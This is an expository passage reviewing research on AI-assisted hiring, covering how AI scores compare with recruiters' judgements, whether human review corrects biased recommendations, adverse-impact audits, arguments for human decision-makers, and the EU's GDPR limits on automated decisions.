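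Avery and colleagues also varied what they told applicants about who would assess the recording. The share who continued was only 3 percentage points lower when applicants expected an AI to assess it, a difference that could be due to chance. The recorded format deterred people far more than expecting an AI assessment did. In a separate survey experiment with 606 people from similar occupations, those who imagined a recorded interview thought the process was less fair than those who imagined a live one did. They also believed the employer had invited a larger share of applicants, which would lower their own chances.

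By contrast, when Jabarian and Henkel's applicants could choose their interviewer, 78% chose the AI. Their AI responded to what people said, unlike a recording, and the two studies also covered different countries and occupations. Results for one kind of AI interview may therefore not apply to the other.

### People and software rate the same interviews

Avery and colleagues then compared human and algorithmic judgement of applicants' completed interviews. A commercial AI tool and professional recruiters independently scored 1,019 of these interviews on the same criteria, such as communication and adaptability. The AI used only transcripts, while the recruiters watched or listened to the recordings. About a year later, the researchers found LinkedIn profiles for roughly 80% of the applicants. The table shows the percentage-point change in an applicant's chance of each outcome for a score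 one standard deviation higher.

| Outcome after about a year | AI score | Recruiter's score |
|---|---|---|
| New job or role | +7.2 | +3.9 |
| In work, among those unemployed when they applied | +7.9 | +1.2 |
| Senior job title | +6.1 | −1.2 |

The recruiters' figures for employment and seniority could easily be due to chance. When the researchers used both scores to predict who would find a new job or role, the recruiter's score added almost nothing (0.9 points, against 6.8 for the AI's). An employer that averaged the two scores would therefore probably have made the prediction worse.

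LinkedIn shows what happened to applicants with both low and high scores, but it measures their quality only roughly. Someone may change jobs because of ambition, contacts or luck, and nobody observed how well these people worked. The evidence that the AI beat the recruiters is statistically stronger for seniority than for the other two outcomes. However, the researchers had not registered seniority as an outcome in advance, and a senior title may largely reflect a position the applicant already held.

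Neither the AI's score nor the recruiters' was a good predictor of who found a new job or role. The AI's score explained about 2% of the variation, and the recruiters' about 0.6%. A vendor's claim that its tool outperforms people can therefore be true even if the tool leaves almost all of the variation unexplained.

The recruiters seem to have lost information in ways an employer could partly fix. Their scores for the first answer correlated above 0.80 with their scores for later answers, compared with about 0.5 for the AI, so they may have formed an impression early and kept it. Nearly half of their scores fell between 3 and 4 out of 5, which did little to separate candidates. Their scores also rose and became less predictive over the course of the day. However, only four recruiters scored the interviews, about 250 each over 15 days. Other people, or the same four with fewer interviews,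 might have done better.

The AI's developers trained it on more than 125,000 interviews, each rated by two or three experts. This could be another case of a formula outperforming the experts it copies, because it applies their standards consistently and their individual quirks cancel out. Most applicants got a rating from only one recruiter, so a fairer comparison would average the ratings of several. Kuncel and colleagues consider such averaging the most promising way to improve human judgement, though it would multiply the cost.

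### The case for human judgement

People evidently don't always use private information well. The usual defence of human judgement is that people have information the model lacks, as MultiCo's sales manager did from seeing the intern at work. But the experts in Kuncel and colleagues' studies often had extra information and still predicted less well, and the managers who overruled the job test most often had the worst results.

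An employer can often keep the information without relying on anyone's overall impression. The sales manager could rate the intern's work on a fixed scale, and a formula could give that rating a set weight alongside the games. This works less well when the important facts are hard to foresee or put on a scale. Hoffman and colleagues point to research on scientific grant proposals, which found that expert reviewers' judgements contained valuable information that was missing from CVs and numerical measures.

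A formula can only weigh what its designers thought to include, so it can misjudge unusual candidates. The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the example of a formula that predicts whether someone will go to the cinema. However good the formula is, anyone who knows that the person has just broken a leg should overrule it. But people see such exceptions too often. Research that Kuncel and colleagues cite found that experts' departures from a consistent rule contained little or no additional insight on average.

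A broken leg is a plain fact with an obvious bearing on the outcome, unlike a feeling that a candidate has "something special". The Turkish degree that the software misread is also a fact of this kind, since a recruiter can point to it in the CV and a colleague can confirm it. The average results for overrides are therefore a poor guide to such corrections, though a much better guide to what happens when a manager simply likes a yellow applicant more than a green one.

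Jobs also change, so a formula fitted to last year's workers may favour the wrong qualities, but Kuncel and colleagues reply that nobody has shown this to be a problem in practice. The main components of managers' jobs looked much the same in the 1990s as in the 1950s. A weighted sum also keeps most of its predictive power when the ideal weights shift, unless a quality that once predicted good performance starts to predict poor performance. In that case, experts could choose new weights and still combine the scores by formula. The same approach works for a post that a firm fills too rarely to collect enough data of its own.

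This reply is convincing for a checklist but less convincing for an opaque model. If the warehouse switched to automated forklifts, a recruiter could delete the two points for a forklift licence from the five-item checklist in a minute, but nobody could make the same change by hand in a model made of 500 decision trees. The firm would have to retrain the model on records of people who had done the new job. Until it had those records, recruiters who understood the change might well judge better than the model.

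Perhaps the most serious objection is that the studies measure the wrong thing. They judge the quality of a hire by supervisors' ratings, months in the job, marks in a mathematics test or a new entry on LinkedIn. A good colleague might calm angry customers or train newcomers and score no higher on any of these. If recruiters look for such people, a study could count their best decisions as mistakes. The output data in Hoffman and colleagues' study address one version of this objection, for jobs where output is easy to count, but they do not settle it for nurses or managers.

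The objection would be stronger if its supporters could show that recruiters pick out these qualities. Without that evidence, it could be used to defend any judgement, however poor, against any evidence. Kuncel and colleagues suggest that for rare and complex jobs, experts should make specific, checkable predictions about how a candidate will behave. For instance, MultiCo's sales manager could have predicted that the intern would keep nine of ten major clients through the first year. If the company had hired the intern and a few similar candidates on trial, it could have found out whether its managers saw something the games had missed.

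## Whether human review stops discrimination

Employers also count on human reviewers to stop a model from discriminating, which is a different task from picking better workers. Bommasani and colleagues test for adverse impact, a gap in selection rates large enough to raise a legal question of discrimination. Like US regulators, they divide one group's selection rate by that of the group with the highest rate. A ratio below 0.8 counts as adverse impact if chance is an unlikely explanation. If 50% of men and 35% of women pass a screening, for example, the ratio is 0.7.

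### Following a biased recommendation

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) had 528 people in the United States screen CVs for high-status jobs, such as nurse practitioner, or low-status ones, such as housekeeper. Each time, participants had four minutes to choose three of five male candidates to interview. Two white candidates and two who were Black, Asian or Hispanic were about equally qualified. The fifth was clearly unsuitable, included to check that participants were paying attention. Names and memberships of student or heritage groups signalled each man's race.

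Participants who avoided the unsuitable candidate had to include one or two white men among their three picks. The researchers counted how often white men were in the majority. Participants first chose without advice and then with simulated AI recommendations. The moderately biased recommendations matched the average preferences of three real language models, which favoured white candidates for both kinds of job. The severely biased ones followed the stereotype completely, with only white men recommended for high-status jobs and only candidates who were not white men for low-status jobs. Some participants saw recommendations with both biases reversed.

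| Advice | High-status jobs: model favours white men | High-status jobs: people do | Low-status jobs: model favours white men | Low-status jobs: people do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49.3% | – | 41.4% |
| Even-handed | 50.0% | 48.8% | 50.0% | 53.7% |
| Moderate bias, as in real models | 73.7% | 75.0% | 76.5% | 70.4% |
| Moderate bias, reversed | 26.3% | 25.0% | 23.5% | 22.7% |
| Severe bias, matching the stereotype | 100% | 90.4% | 0% | 13.8% |
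| Severe bias, reversed | 0% | 9.3% | 100% | 84.8% |

Under moderate bias, people's choices did not differ detectably from the model's. They resisted severe bias a little, but still followed most of it. When the model was moderately biased towards white men for high-status jobs, 87.5% of the qualified white candidates got an interview, compared with 62.5% of the others. The ratio of these rates was 0.71, well below 0.8, even though a person made every choice. Under severe bias, the ratio was 0.58.

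A low opinion of the advice protected participants from its bias only in some cases. Participants who called the recommendations unimportant barely changed their choices when severe bias matched the stereotype, but their choices shifted by about 49 percentage points when the bias went against it. They may have recognised prejudice only when it took a familiar form. The finding comes from an exploratory analysis, so it is tentative and needs further research.

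The experiment also included an implicit-association test, which many employers use in training on unconscious bias. People sort words and pictures as fast as they can, and differences in speed indicate whether they associate race with status. Participants who took the test before screening candidates chose those who did not fit the stereotype up to 13 percentage points more often than participants who took it afterwards. The order of the tasks had a statistically clear effect overall, but none of the comparisons between particular groups was clear on its own. Test scores did not predict participants' choices, so any benefit may have come from the reminder about stereotypes rather than from the test itself.

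The design made the advice unusually easy to follow. The four candidates were equally good, so participants lost nothing by following the model, and no real applicant missed an interview. Participants did not have to be recruiters, although those with hiring experience did not appear to choose differently.

### Telling people about the bias

Unlike these participants, people in an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre were warned about bias. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) describes the experiment, in which 1,411 professionals in Italy and Germany chose between candidates. Half worked in human resources and chose whom to hire, and half worked in banking and chose whom to lend to.

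The candidates were members of the public who had earlier added up numbers for five minutes and decided how much of a loan to pay back. Each professional saw 12 pairs of candidates and chose one from each pair, knowing each candidate's gender, nationality, age, education, income and interview score. The professionals' pay depended on how well one of their chosen candidates had done.

About a third of the professionals worked without advice. Another third had advice from a model that used all six facts and favoured men strongly and Germans less strongly. The rest had a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality. The researchers told people which model they had, and warned those with the six-fact model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. The screen also showed how the model graded each fact, so a man might have two plus signs beside "male" and a woman two minus signs beside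 "female".

Despite the warning, people followed the biased model as often as the fair one and rated the two equally fair. But they followed neither closely. Even when one candidate had a much better grade, they chose that candidate only about 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

This weak influence was still enough to change who got chosen. Without advice, the professionals favoured women and Germans. With the fair model, the preference for women disappeared, and with the biased one it turned into a preference for men. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), a longer account of the experiment, instead reports that the bias against men shrank overall with the biased model and fully reversed only among male professionals. The biased model also made people choose Italians less often. This change was larger among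 Italian professionals, who had shown no bias against Italians without advice.

The fair model did not remove people's own biases. German professionals still preferred Germans. People who had stated a preference for a group beforehand chose it more often, and their preferences influenced their choices about as much with either model as without one.

Interviews with 13 of the professionals suggest why the warning had so little effect. They generally put their employer's interests ahead of fairness when the two conflicted, and some would accept a discriminatory recommendation if it fitted the company's strategy. One banker said, "A bank is there to make money, not to help people." The experiment created a similar conflict, because participants would have earned more by following the biased model than by following the fair one. Most interviewees did not know whether their company had an organised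 way to prevent discrimination, especially by AI.

The interviewees also wanted clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation, and feedback on whether their decisions had been right. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) supports such guidelines and adds that employers should monitor the results continuously. Thirteen volunteers cannot represent a profession, but their answers suggest that guidelines would need to cover cases where the fairer choice costs the employer money. A general instruction to use good judgement would not change how people like this banker decide.

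### A working recruitment platform

Results from Jobindex, the Danish job portal, are more encouraging. Its recruiters can look at a model's list of candidates before searching the CV database themselves, or skip the list. Kaya, who works for Jobindex, and Bogers compared the results by gender for 58,765 jobs between April 2023 and July 2025. They divided the share of women with a CV online whom recruiters contacted by the same share for men. To see what the model would have done alone, they took as many of its top candidates for each job as the recruiter had contacted.

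| Who chose the candidates | Women's contact rate divided by men's |
|---|---|
| The model alone, all jobs | 0.699 |
| Recruiters who skipped the list | 0.813 |
| Recruiters who looked at the list first | 0.854 |
| – their choices from the list | 0.791 |
| – their choices from later searches | 0.876 |

Kaya and Bogers conclude that recruiters and the model together produce fairer lists than either does alone. However, recruiters chose when to look at the list, partly based on the industry and how difficult the job seemed, so the jobs where they looked may differ from those where they did not. The model's own ratio was 0.710 for the jobs where recruiters looked and 0.699 for all jobs, which implies roughly 0.68 for the rest. The model's choices were therefore already more balanced for the jobs where recruiters looked, and a difference between the jobs could explain much of the gap between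 0.813 and 0.854.

It is safer to compare the recruiters with the model on the same jobs. Where recruiters looked at the list, the model alone would have had a ratio of 0.710, and the recruiters reached 0.854. They corrected a good part of the model's imbalance, but not all of it.

How they did so is unclear, because Jobindex hides candidates' names, photos and gender from recruiters. Kaya and Bogers think closer attention helps. When recruiters searched without the list, the ratio was 0.687 for the CVs that appeared on their screens and 0.813 for the people they contacted. The ratio was even higher when recruiters searched after using the list, but that may be because they had already picked the best-matching men from it and found fewer such men left to add.

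The ratios do not measure discrimination alone, because they compare everyone with a CV online, qualified or not. If Jobindex had more vacancies for electricians than for nurses, the ratio could fall without anyone treating a woman unfairly. But the gap remains among people in the same line of work. Recruiters contacted men at a higher rate in about 85% of the 87 job categories, including childcare, where most CVs belong to women.

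### Why the results differ

The studies differ in how far the advice moved people from the choices they would have made alone. In Wilson and colleagues' experiment, participants given severely biased advice moved between two thirds and four fifths of the way towards the model's choices. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, even the strongest recommendations moved people only about a tenth of the way.

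If reviewers blend their own judgement with the model's, the result falls between the two. Review then reduces discrimination only if the reviewers are less biased than the model and give their own judgement enough weight. The American participants showed no clear racial preference without advice, but gave their own judgement little weight. The Italian and German professionals relied heavily on their own judgement, but it had its own biases. Jobindex's recruiters also contacted women at a lower rate than men when they searched alone, but they were more even-handed than the model and often departed from its list.

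The American participants may have followed the advice so closely because they had to choose between nearly equal CVs, so a recommendation was enough to decide between them. The European professionals could see differences in education and income, and cared about them. Disclosing the bias seems to have mattered less, since people followed the fair model just as rarely as the biased one. But everyone who had a model also received a description of it, so the experiment cannot show how people would have treated a hidden bias.

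A reviewer who chooses a whole list of candidates can also balance it, which is impossible when picking one person from a pair. A Jobindex recruiter contacts many people for each job, so they can keep the model's good suggestions and look elsewhere for people it missed. Recruiters there also do this work every day and see how candidates respond, whereas participants in the American experiment saw each kind of bias only once and so could not notice a pattern.

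### When every rejection looks defensible

Even an attentive, unprejudiced reviewer can miss discrimination, because it may not be visible in any single case. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply to be warehouse supervisors, and the two groups are equally qualified. The software passes everyone whose file has no weaknesses and rejects everyone with two or more, such as a career gap and a missing forklift licence. Among people with exactly one weakness, it passes half the men but only a fifth of the women.

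| Weaknesses in the file | Men who apply | Men who pass | Women who apply | Women who pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| One | 60 | 30 | 60 | 12 |
| Two or more | 20 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 50 | 100 | 32 |

A recruiter who reviews all 118 rejections will find a genuine weakness in every file. If the software gives "no forklift licence" as its reason, the recruiter can confirm this from the CV. The recruiter might reasonably approve every rejection, even though women pass at only 0.64 times the men's rate. The evidence of unequal treatment is in the files of the 30 men who passed despite having a weakness, and nobody has asked the recruiter to review those. Similarly, in Wilson and colleagues' experiment, any three of the four qualified candidates were a defensible choice, and the bias appeared only when the researchers added up the choices.

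An employer that compares the totals would notice the gap immediately. Chance alone would produce a gap this large only about one time in a hundred. With half as many applicants and the same pass rates, however, the gap would no longer be statistically significant by the usual standard. Comparing group rates therefore works best in screening, where there are many applicants. An employer that dismisses ten people a year may have too few cases to detect even serious discrimination.

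### What group rates reveal

Employers and vendors also have to choose which decisions to count together. Bommasani and colleagues found that, across all positions, pymetrics' game-based models recommended 58.3% of white applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which raises no concern under the US four-fifths rule. An earlier analysis by pymetrics' researchers had also pooled all the applications and found no problem.

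But pooling can hide discrimination. If a vendor's models recommended only men as doctors and only women as nurses, the overall rates for men and women could still be equal. Bommasani and colleagues therefore tested each position separately and found adverse impact against Black applicants in 10.6% of positions and against Asian applicants in 5.3%. Those positions received about 26% of applications from Black applicants and 15% of applications from Asian applicants, respectively. The adverse impact occurred even though the games include no questions about race and pymetrics tries to remove bias from every model it builds.

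The researchers tested only positions where at least 30 applicants had stated their race, and about 60% of applicants had not. They therefore think the true extent of adverse impact is larger. They also used a stricter statistical standard than usual, because testing hundreds of positions is bound to produce some false alarms. By the ordinary standard, 17.6% of positions had adverse impact against Black applicants. New York City requires bias audits of hiring software, but the city's example calculation appears to pool positions and employers, which could hide adverse impact in individual positions.

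Even an employer that tested each of its own positions would miss some patterns. Among people who applied for ten positions through pymetrics, 4% were recommended for none, more than chance would predict. The vendor reuses an applicant's game results for up to 330 days, so models that select for similar traits tend to reject the same people. Bommasani and colleagues compared this with an earlier study of 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies. In that study, repeated rejections were about as common as they would be if each company decided independently.

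These repeated rejections do not necessarily affect one racial group more than others, and they might stop if people applied elsewhere. When the researchers had pymetrics run a sample of applicants through 495 models, even the least successful person got 52 recommendations. But a recruiter at any one company would see only that company's rejection, and could not know that nine other companies had rejected the same person.

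### Whether one person was wronged

Group rates can show that software discriminated without showing which people it harmed. In the warehouse example, the software rejected 48 women who had one weakness in their files. Eighteen of them would have passed if it had treated one weakness the same way in women's files as in men's, but the totals do not show which 18.

The pymetrics data have the same limit on a larger scale. Black applicants sent 39,986 applications to the positions with adverse impact against them. If pymetrics had recommended them at the same rate as the most successful group, another 11,513 of these applications, or about 29 in every 100, would have led to a recommendation, but nobody can identify which ones. A reviewer could at least change the name on a CV and run the model again, but a record of how someone played a game contains no name or stated race to change.

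The rates also do not show whether the rejected applicants would have done the job well, or whether the employer could have chosen equally good staff with a smaller gap. Under US law, adverse impact can justify an investigation and count as evidence in court, but does not by itself make a practice illegal. Lichtenberg (2026) goes too far in writing, in *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’*, that federal guidelines define these results as discriminatory. Harver, which owns pymetrics, did not respond to Lichtenberg's request for comment.

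Equal rejection rates do not prove fair treatment. Software that misreads foreign qualifications could reject men and women at the same rate, so a check by gender would not reveal the error. An applicant with a Turkish degree could still lose a place because of it, and someone would have to open that applicant's file to find the mistake.

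## What a human decision-maker offers the person being judged

A recruiter who opened the Turkish applicant's file might notice the misread degree, but better software might too. Even if the firm fixed this fault and its model then made no more mistakes than its recruiters would, applicants might still lose something by having no person involved in the decision. There are at least four arguments that they would: a person can consider facts that no rule covers, understand what the decision means to the applicant, hear a challenge, and answer for the result.

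### Facts that no rule foresaw

Another applicant for the warehouse job has a two-year gap between jobs. The model receives "gap: 24 months" and lowers the score. A recruiter who reads the cover letter learns that the applicant spent those two years managing supplies at an earthquake relief camp, which is similar to a warehouse supervisor's work.

In *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops* (2022), Binns argues that only human judgement can meaningfully provide individual justice, which means assessing each case on its own merits without generalising from earlier ones. The argument starts from the premise that people deserve this kind of assessment. In *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (2019), Binns connects the idea to Aristotle, who thought that general rules could not settle some questions about human behaviour.

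The second premise is that a model always generalises. It treats everyone with the same inputs alike, based on what happened with earlier people whose inputs were similar. Binns points out that this is true even of models that meet the technical standard of "individual fairness", which requires similar results for similar people. The third premise is that a person can consider information the model does not use and reason about it in ways nobody planned. If all three premises hold, a process without people cannot provide individual justice, however accurate it is.

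Recruiters generalise too. A recruiter who gives credit for the relief work relies on a belief, drawn from other cases, about what such work teaches people. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) reports that simple decision trees with a few cues can accurately model judges' bail decisions. A person may therefore apply a cruder rule than the algorithm does while appearing to consider the whole case.

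A defender of individual justice can reply that people can at least decide what matters after seeing the case, whereas the designer of a checklist has to decide beforehand. This is a good reply when the model is a checklist or a tree ensemble, but a weaker one when it is a language model, which can read the cover letter and give credit for relief work that its developers never thought about. The model learned to do this from other people's writing, but the recruiter also learned from other people.

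Binns adds that individual justice has to coexist with consistency and non-discrimination. If one recruiter gives credit for relief work and another does not, the second recruiter's applicants have a fair complaint. Binns also cautions that human judgement may not be equally available to everyone. Under the referral rule, an applicant who scores 0.46 gets a recruiter's attention and one who scores 0.05 does not, although the second may have the more unusual history.

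*The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (2022) argues more modestly that when a decision can seriously harm someone, the decision-maker should weigh that person's circumstances alongside other considerations, but need not decide in their favour. On this view, the firm would owe more to an employee it might dismiss than to an applicant it might not interview.

### Being understood

According to the argument from respect, a serious decision should treat someone as a person and not as an object to be sorted, which requires a decision-maker who could imagine being in that person's position and exchange reasons with them. Software can do neither, so on this view a person should decide. *Does Explainable AI Have Moral Value?* (2023) defends the requirement for such a decision-maker by arguing that moral duties hold between parties who could, in principle, swap roles. Scoring software,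 unlike a recruiter, could never become a job applicant.

People who imagine an automated decision often describe a lack of respect or empathy. In *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'* (2018), a participant responded sarcastically to a case in which an automated system refused an employee a promotion: "This really makes you feel like a valued employee!" A Finnish participant in *A cold, technical decision-maker* (2020) wanted "someone who explains it empathically, not just the machine, which says 'You're bad'."

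But a human decision-maker may show no respect. A recruiter who rejects a file after two seconds, or because of a foreign surname, arguably treats the applicant worse than software would. People also don't always feel insulted by dealing with a machine. In Jabarian and Henkel's experiment, 78% of the applicants given a choice preferred an AI interviewer, although human recruiters still made the hiring decisions. *Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence and Automated Decision-Making* (2022) notes that nobody has yet worked out the criteria for when an automated decision violates someone's dignity.

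Defenders can reply that the careless recruiter could have done what the applicant is entitled to demand, while software cannot. This is little comfort to the applicant who gets the careless recruiter. The argument therefore supports human involvement only when the people involved pay attention.

### Someone to hear a challenge

Any process can go wrong, so people should be able to challenge decisions that seriously affect them. To do this, they need to know the reasons for the decision, and they need someone who can listen to an argument the process did not anticipate and has the power to change the result. Running the model again on the same inputs provides neither the reasons nor such a person. A person must therefore be available, as some laws on automated decisions already require. *The Case Against Explainability* (2023) points out that reasons are valuable even without an appeal. Nobody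 can appeal against a supreme court's decision, but its published reasons let people criticise it in detail.

However, software might handle many challenges to a decision better than people do. The Turkish applicant could see "no degree" on a web page, upload the certificate and get a new score within seconds. A recruiter might take three weeks to reply and then defer to the old score.

An automatic correction would not help the applicant who worked at the relief camp, though, because the record of a two-year gap is accurate. That applicant argues that the firm should not count such a gap against anyone, and only someone with authority over the rule can accept or reject that argument.

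The person who reviews an appeal need not have taken part in the original decision. If 2% of the firm's 9,800 rejected applicants appealed, reading their files at six minutes each would take about 20 hours, compared with 1,000 hours for reading every file. But many wrongly rejected applicants would not appeal, because they would have no reason to suspect a mistake.

### Someone to answer for the result

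The fourth argument starts from the premise that when a decision wrongs someone, somebody should have to explain it, put it right and, if necessary, take the blame. Only someone who could have acted differently can do this. Software makes no such choices, so a person has to be responsible, and the usual candidate is the person who approved the decision.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish has shown how that last step can go wrong. Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for cases where the nearest human operator takes the blame for a failure despite having had little control over it. The operator shields the technology from blame, much as a car's crumple zone shields the driver from the force of a crash. One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected. Much of the blame fell on the pilots, although reliance on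 automation had left them with little practice at flying by hand in such conditions.

A recruiter with thirty seconds per file and an unexplained score is in a similar position. *Held to a Higher Standard?* (Fisher and Howardson, 2022) describes a theory that people assigning blame at work look for a harm, a breach of a moral standard and a decision-maker who had a real alternative. By this test, blaming the recruiter for missing the Turkish degree would be unfair.

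The responsibility argument can still hold despite this objection if blame goes to the people who had choices. People at the firm bought the model, picked the 50 example employees, and decided that thirty seconds per file was enough. They can be responsible without looking at individual applications. The argument supports involving a person in each decision only if that person has enough time, information and authority to reject the model's output.

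It may still be hard to find anyone to hold responsible. The vendor, the personnel department and the recruiter can each truthfully say they did not foresee a particular error, and an opaque model makes these claims easier to believe. According to the theory Fisher and Howardson describe, "If no one is to blame, there is no social injustice," though the Turkish applicant would probably disagree. A firm can avoid this dispute by deciding who is responsible for errors before it starts using the model.

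### What job seekers choose

To test whether people value these things for reasons other than accuracy, an experiment has to vary accuracy separately. In *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026) did this with 1,919 job seekers in the United States. Each participant saw eight pairs of imaginary hiring systems and chose the one in each pair they would prefer to be evaluated by. The researchers randomly varied who made the decision, which protections the system offered, and whether it wrongly rejected 10%, 20% or 30% of qualified applicants.

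The table shows how many percentage points each feature added to the chance that a job seeker would choose a system. The last column shows how much this gain changed between the lowest and highest error rates.

| Feature | Gain | Change in the gain as wrongful rejections rise from 10% to 30% |
|---|---|---|
| A human decides, with help from AI | 27.2 | −4.6 |
| Appeal to a human after a rejection | 15.6 | +0.1 |
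| Option of a human evaluation from the start | 12.9 | +0.5 |
| Meaningful explanation | 12.8 | +1.0 |
| Independent bias audit | 6.8 | +1.2 |

Having a human decide was worth about as much as cutting wrongful rejections from 30% to 10%, which added 28.5 points.

The value people placed on an appeal hardly changed when mistakes became three times as common, though it should have risen if they wanted appeals only to correct mistakes. The values of an explanation, a human decision and an audit hardly changed either. All four changes were within the five-point margin that the researchers had set in advance as negligible. A human decision was worth 28.5 points at a 10% error rate, 28.9 at 20% and 23.9 at 30%. The drop at 30% depends on the statistical method, but the error-correction theory predicts a rise.

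Wang and colleagues conclude that applicants may value procedure partly for its own sake, for instance because it shows respect. They also mention other explanations. Job seekers may doubt that appeals work in a system that makes many mistakes, or may take the offer of an appeal as a sign that the system is more accurate than its stated error rate suggests. Participants may also have counted the attractive features without thinking about how they interact. Their average pay implies that the survey took about five minutes. The choices were hypothetical, and the appeals involved no delay or effort.

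One result suggests that job seekers did not think much about which mistakes a person could catch. In one process in the experiment, the AI made suggestions and a human decided on every applicant. In the other, the AI screened applicants first and a human chose among those who passed, so nobody would see the people the AI had rejected. Job seekers preferred the first process by only 3 points, and the gap did not grow as wrongful rejections became more common.

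In *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) examined what people think a human adds. They interviewed 21 people who rent out holiday homes, then asked 223 others to judge a city's plan to detect illegal holiday rentals. In one version, AI sent warning letters by itself. In the other, AI flagged properties and a civil servant decided whether to send a warning.

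Participants rated the process with a civil servant as more capable and more benevolent (inclined to treat owners with goodwill) than AI alone. But its average benevolence score was still negative, at −0.49 on a scale from −3 to 3, compared with −1.68 for AI alone. Participants who thought the decision-maker was capable and principled also tended to think the process was fair. Perceived benevolence had no clear effect of its own on perceived fairness, which gives the argument from respect less support than one might expect.

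The civil servant's role may have mattered. In earlier studies that Yurrita and colleagues cite, adding a human who only supervised the algorithm made no clear difference to how fair people thought it was. But no single experiment compared the two roles, and landlords facing a city's enforcement may react differently from job applicants, who can apply elsewhere.

### Why people seem easier to understand

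People may also object to algorithms because they think algorithms miss relevant circumstances. Newman, Fast and Harmon (2020) studied decisions about promotions, dismissals and bonuses. According to *Perceived Opacity Increases Workplace Algorithm Aversion* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2023), they found that people saw algorithmic decisions as reducing everything to numbers and ignoring context. This made the decisions seem less fair than human ones and weakened commitment to the employer. The complaint is partly about accuracy, because a decision that ignores relevant context may well be wrong. An employer could answer some of it by showing which circumstances its algorithm takes into account.

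Zhao and colleagues ran four experiments in China to test whether opacity causes such reactions. In one, 179 people read about a company that had set its annual bonuses. Half read that the decision was made by an experienced manager's team after "a series of deliberations", and half that it was made by a reliable algorithm after "a series of calculations". Those who read about the algorithm found the decision less acceptable. They also rated their understanding of it lower, at 5.02 out of 7, compared with 5.44 for the human decision. This difference in understanding statistically accounted for much of the difference in acceptance.

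Although neither group learned how the bonuses were set, the participants who read about the manager's team felt that they understood the decision better, perhaps because they could imagine people discussing it. People who dislike algorithms may also be less willing to say that they understand them, in which case their dislike would cause the lower reported understanding rather than result from it.

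In another experiment, with 180 participants, people found a CV-screening algorithm more acceptable when they were given a description of the qualities it assessed. However, the description also said that the algorithm had passed internal tests and could do the job perfectly, so participants may have responded to this praise instead of the added transparency.

### What people want and what they are owed

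An employer has a reason to accommodate people's preferences, but cost or accuracy can outweigh it. What an employer owes someone does not depend on how many people ask for it. Participants in *A cold, technical decision-maker* liked human decision-makers partly because people vary, so someone who approached several of them might eventually get a favourable answer. No one is entitled to keep asking until somebody says yes, though it is easy to see why an applicant would want to.

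Preferences can also conflict with applicants' interests. Wang and colleagues' results imply that the average job seeker would accept nearly 200 more wrongful rejections per 1,000 qualified applicants in return for a human decision. Someone wrongly rejected as a result might regret that preference. People may also put up with treatment they think is wrong. In the same survey, 7.8% doubted that employers had the right to use AI in this way but still intended to apply to those that did. A large number of applications is therefore poor evidence that applicants accept the process.

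The arguments from contestation and responsibility make the strongest case that the person being judged is owed something. If a firm rejects someone because its software misread a degree, that person should be able to get the mistake corrected and find out who is responsible, whether or not most applicants care. It is harder to show that every applicant is owed individual consideration, particularly when the firm must turn down thousands of people. The case for it is stronger when the harm is greater and the person has fewer alternatives. An applicant can try another warehouse, but a dismissed worker may lose their whole income, which is one reason to take Uber drivers' complaints about automated dismissal seriously.

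### When a person only signs

A human who is only nominally involved provides almost none of these goods. A manager who clicks "reject" without opening the file learns nothing about the relief camp, so the applicant gets neither individual justice nor any understanding of their situation. *Does Explainable AI Have Moral Value?* argues that someone who approves an opaque system's decision without knowing the reasons for it acts as an instrument of the system. The only reason they could give the applicant is that "the AI said so".

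A signature helps an applicant contest a decision only if it gives the applicant the name of someone to contact who can reopen the case. It also identifies someone to hold responsible, but that person may have had little control over the decision, which is the problem Elish warns about.

Applicants may be just as pleased by the appearance of human involvement as by actual involvement. Wang and colleagues' job seekers responded to a line of text saying that a human decides, and could not find out how carefully. In Zhao and colleagues' fourth experiment, participants gave a higher average liking rating to an algorithm with the name "Archie" and a first-person introduction than to one described impersonally (9.40 against 8.68, on a scale from 2 to 14), although the introduction included no further explanation of its decisions. An employer could therefore gain much of the goodwill of human involvement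 by adding a friendly name or a recruiter's signature. Applicants could not tell from a rejection letter whether a person had really considered their file, but they might if they could ask the recruiter what in it had counted against them.

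## What the law counts as human involvement

At the warehouse firm, a recruiter sees a score of 0.46 beside the name of the applicant with the Turkish degree and clicks "reject". The applicant's rights depend mainly on whether a person was really involved in the decision under data protection rules in the EU, the UK and California, but on whether the score influenced the decision under a new law in Colorado.

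What the recruiter did before clicking therefore matters. Suppose one recruiter looks only at the score and clicks "reject" after two seconds, while another, who has the authority to let the applicant through, reads the CV for six minutes before clicking "reject". The second recruiter may also overlook the degree, but a careful review with the wrong result can still satisfy these laws, because they mostly regulate how an employer reaches a decision.

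### The EU's limits on automated decisions

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the EU since 2018, restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. The preamble gives online recruitment without human intervention as an example. An employer may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. When the employer relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

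The EU's data protection regulators said in 2018 guidelines that human involvement must be more than a token gesture and must come from someone who can change the decision and who considers all the relevant data. They rejected a literal reading of "solely", under which a two-second click would take any rejection outside Article 22. The two-second recruiter fails the regulators' test, and the six-minute recruiter probably passes it.

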